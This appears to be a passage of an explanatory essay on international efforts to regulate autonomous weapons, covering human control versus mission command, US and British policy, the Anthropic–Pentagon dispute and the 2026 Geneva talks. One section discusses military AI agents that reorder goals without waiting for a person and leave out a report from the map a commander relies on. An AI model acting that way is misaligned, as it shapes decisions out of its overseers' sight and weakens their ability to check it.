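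The delegates also argued over a draft that let people exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" that the attack will be lawful. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care from capacity, warning that a state could satisfy this wording with an honest judgement before launch, whatever its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. The commander who checked the fields took care, but she cannot stop the attack if the link is down when the radar reaches the market.

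### Command instead of control

Some governments and researchers want people to exercise judgement throughout a weapon's life, from design and testing to the orders for a particular mission. Britain's delegate told the Geneva meeting that focusing on one stage would miss important kinds of governance. Israel's delegate went further, arguing that the law does not require a human determination for each use. In his view, people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and activation, as long as the result is lawful.

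Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) offer a military version of this idea in *Meaningful Human Command*. For years, much of the debate has been about "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues think this concept assumes that machines can do little by themselves and that people will micromanage them. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, modelled on the way many Western armies already treat subordinates.

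Under this approach, known as mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and the result she wants, sets the rules and the acceptable risk, and monitors progress. Her subordinates decide how to achieve the result. The practice goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command.

For the radar mission, the commander might order a lieutenant to blind the enemy's air defences until four o'clock without endangering the village. A good lieutenant would understand that the radar beside the market is no longer worth attacking, even if nobody had mentioned a market. A drone trained only to recognise radar vehicles would not understand this. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines can meet some principles of mission command only in certain contexts. They also cite Australian doctrine, in which trust depends on competence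 at the assigned task. So an armed force could trust the drone to find radars without trusting it to judge when not to attack one.

### When software takes the initiative

Davidovic has warned that language models may do much of an officer's judging before a proposed strike reaches the officer. She is also suspicious of agents that show the kind of initiative mission command encourages. Agents combine a language model with tools such as databases and sensors. An agent plans a step, carries it out, checks the result and repeats this until it reaches its goal.

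She argues that such agents take over both initiative and interpretation. If an agent is not confident that an object is a target, it can send another sensor to look or try a different analysis, and it decides when to ask a person. It also interprets incomplete or conflicting reports. It can divide an order such as "maintain air superiority" into smaller goals and, when a new aircraft appears, reorder them without waiting for a person.

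Davidovic points out that international discussions concentrate on judgement when or before someone deploys a weapon. By then, an agent may already have shaped the decision. Suppose an agent prepared the radar mission by choosing where to point the cameras, concluding that three warm objects in the fields were radars, and leaving out an old report that the enemy sometimes parks radars in the village. The commander sets careful limits, but she bases them on the agent's map, which doesn't reflect that report.

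Human intelligence officers also take the initiative and interpret reports, and few people think this deprives a commander of her judgement. But an agent has no legal duties, whereas Article 57 binds everyone who plans an attack. An agent may also work too fast for anyone to question each step. Davidovic concludes that, for the foreseeable future, militaries cannot justifiably use some of these agents to combine battlefield data and manage battles. This is convincing if nobody can inspect the agent's choices before the strike, but less so if the agent lists the reports it discarded and someone has time to read the list.

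She considers a ban on these uses but rejects it as unrealistic. The Pentagon is instead encouraging them. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

### American and British policy

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, though readers often think it does, and it permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Senior officials must review most new types before development and again before use. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions.

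The word "appropriate" lets the same rule cover a gun that has two seconds to stop a missile and a drone that searches for two hours. It also leaves the hardest question, whether two hours near a village is too long, to the commanders the rule is supposed to restrain.

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the weapon live or setting its limits beforehand. In 2026 the government considered dropping the requirement that humans always choose the targets. How much that would change depends on whether "choosing" a target means picking the individual vehicle or only specifying what the weapon may attack and where. The commander of the radar drone specified a type of vehicle and an area without picking the vehicle beside the market.

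### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also limit how its products are used. In early 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude language models, refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a February statement that the best current models were not reliable enough for this and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital for defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

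The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

Judging by these statements, the two sides disagreed more about who may decide than about what the Pentagon should do now. The Pentagon has a point that elected governments, not suppliers, answer for how a country fights. Anthropic also has a point that a manufacturer knows its product's weaknesses, and "lawful" is a loose limit when the law doesn't state how reliable a weapon must be.

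Anthropic's restriction would not have stopped the radar drone if the drone used ordinary image recognition. The company also did not object to the military using Claude for intelligence analysis and planning, where Davidovic expects human judgement to lose its effect. She cites the dispute as one of the events that revealed how widely the American military uses and plans to use language models.

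### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* describes the two kinds as weapons whose effects people cannot adequately foresee or control, and weapons designed or used to attack people directly.

The radar drone looks for vehicles, so it is not in the second category, even though its missiles would probably kill the crews. It could be in the first if tests showed that it sometimes attacked television vans with satellite dishes and nobody could predict when. A program that kept learning during the flight would be even harder to predict.

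The ban on targeting people would avoid most of the difficulty of judging whether someone is surrendering, wounded or a member of an armed group. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, warned that current systems cannot understand context as people do, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. But the ban would be hard to verify, because a software update could make a drone that looks for radars look for people instead.

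### What the experts agreed in September

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026.

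Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text a week later, as recorded in another unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The text defines autonomous weapons, affirms that the law of war applies to them, and requires control and human judgement to ensure that their use complies with the international law applicable in armed conflict. It also covers accountability and ways to reduce risk, and requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

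The definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its makers designed it for. On the last evening, the chair explained how it treats groups of targets. A system counts as autonomous if it chooses which objects to attack within a category, as the radar drone does. If the commander had instead sent the drone to attack three particular vehicles, the definition would apparently not cover it.

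States spent much of the final week debating the order of the words "judgement" and "control". Earlier drafts had required "human judgement and control", which Israel thought could imply that people must control a weapon continuously. The chair changed this to "control and human judgment". Pakistan disliked the new order because it could suggest that a machine might exercise the control. Turkey put on record its understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

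The final version also dropped content that supporters of a treaty wanted. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had welcomed the draft as reflecting areas of agreement. Afterwards, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, and lists what the final version lacks.

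| What the text lost | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| References to design and development | Engineers make many of a weapon's choices before any commander sees it |
| References to ethical considerations | Some objections to these weapons do not depend on whether they break the law |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Testers could check a weapon against these |
| References to international law in general | Other rules, such as human rights law, may also apply |

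The last loss may be smaller than it looks, because the chair used the wider phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human Rights Watch reads the text as covering only the law of war, but Norway's delegate had taken similar American wording to include human rights law wherever it applies in war.

The third loss is more serious. Human Rights Watch had already objected in January, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), that an earlier draft no longer required effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The requirement that people can understand a weapon's expected effects is a weaker substitute, because an officer who understands that a weapon is unreliable could still meet it.

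The experts also dropped a paragraph from their December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). Under that paragraph, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. According to the United Nations transcript of the 3 September session, the chair explained that some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations.

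### Would a treaty add anything?

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. Russia's delegate said that the law of war applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing case for extra restrictions in advance. He argued that autonomous weapons have great advantages and can reduce the harm of war. He also argued that people must control these weapons, but that each state should decide how. Russia considers it counterproductive to discuss the subject outside the Geneva convention.

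The United States prefers national guidelines and non-binding international ones. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility in the September text, including on human judgement. Pakistan's delegate said the Americans proposed that people could apply their judgement through direct or indirect control, including steps taken before the weapon is used. Israel's delegate said the Americans also suggested that people should weigh the relevant factors in good faith, using the information reasonably available at the time. The United States has argued in Geneva since 2018 that automation can make attacks more precise and so protect civilians.

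There are serious arguments against a new treaty. The legal rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already forbid the worst uses of autonomous weapons, and a treaty that required a person to approve every strike could outlaw defences that save lives. A ban might also restrain only the states that obey it.

Supporters of a treaty answer that general rules leave too much undecided. Austria's delegate warned that each country would otherwise interpret the law in its own way and so weaken it. Panama's delegate argued that human control is needed to establish who is responsible if a weapon's attack is a war crime. In den Bosch told Reuters that some states see gaps in accountability because the law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines.

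The radar mission shows one possible gap. If the link is down when the radar reaches the market, the commander will not learn that she should cancel the attack. Opponents of a treaty can reply that she also had a duty to choose a suitable weapon and set safe limits before launch. That is a good reply, but states disagree about which limits this duty requires, and a treaty could specify some.

### The vote in October and the conference in November

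On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* lists five states that voted against it: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. According to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher in Paris, China is being deliberately ambiguous when it says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

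The resolution could not force the members of the Geneva convention to negotiate. They met on 16 November for their review conference, which is held every five years. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted a treaty within one year. Russia held up the opening day by demanding that observers speak only at the end.

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. Anews reports that the experts have two years to prepare an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says the mandate is to "develop" the instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Supporters of a treaty got a schedule closer to the one they wanted, but only a promise to consider making the instrument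 binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Because the convention works by consensus, Russia or the United States could still block a binding text in two years. The other states could then write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined those treaties, so a new one might not bind the countries with some of the most advanced autonomous weapons.

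### Who has to notice the market?

Most of these rules would let the commander launch the radar drone. They differ more over who must plan for the possibility that the radar is driven into the village.

| Rule or proposal | May the drone choose its own targets? | Who has to allow for the market? |
|---|---|---|
| Asaro's principle | No | The person who approves each strike |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, after testing and any required review | The commander and operator, to whatever degree is "appropriate" |
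| Britain's 2022 policy | Yes, with human involvement that suits the context | A live supervisor, or whoever sets the limits |
| Red Cross proposal | Yes, if its effects are predictable and it does not target people | The commander, when she limits the area, time and targets |
| Norway's proposed wording | Yes, if people can still act on a new judgement | The commander, again during the flight if circumstances change |
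| Israel's proposed wording | Yes, if its use will be lawful | Anyone from the designer to the commander |
| Russia's position | Yes, under whatever control the state chooses | Whoever the state makes responsible |

A no-fire zone around the village would protect the market under any of these rules, even with the link down. The enemy could exploit it by parking every radar there, but an officer approving each strike would face much the same problem.

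The zone works because the commander could foresee that a vehicle might enter the village. It would not help if a school bus broke down beside a radar in the fields. Under Asaro's principle, someone would have to look before the drone fired. Norway's wording would require the commander to act if she learned of the bus, but she might not learn of it in time. If she relied only on limits set before launch, the children's safety would depend on whether the software could recognise a bus and was programmed to hold fire near one.
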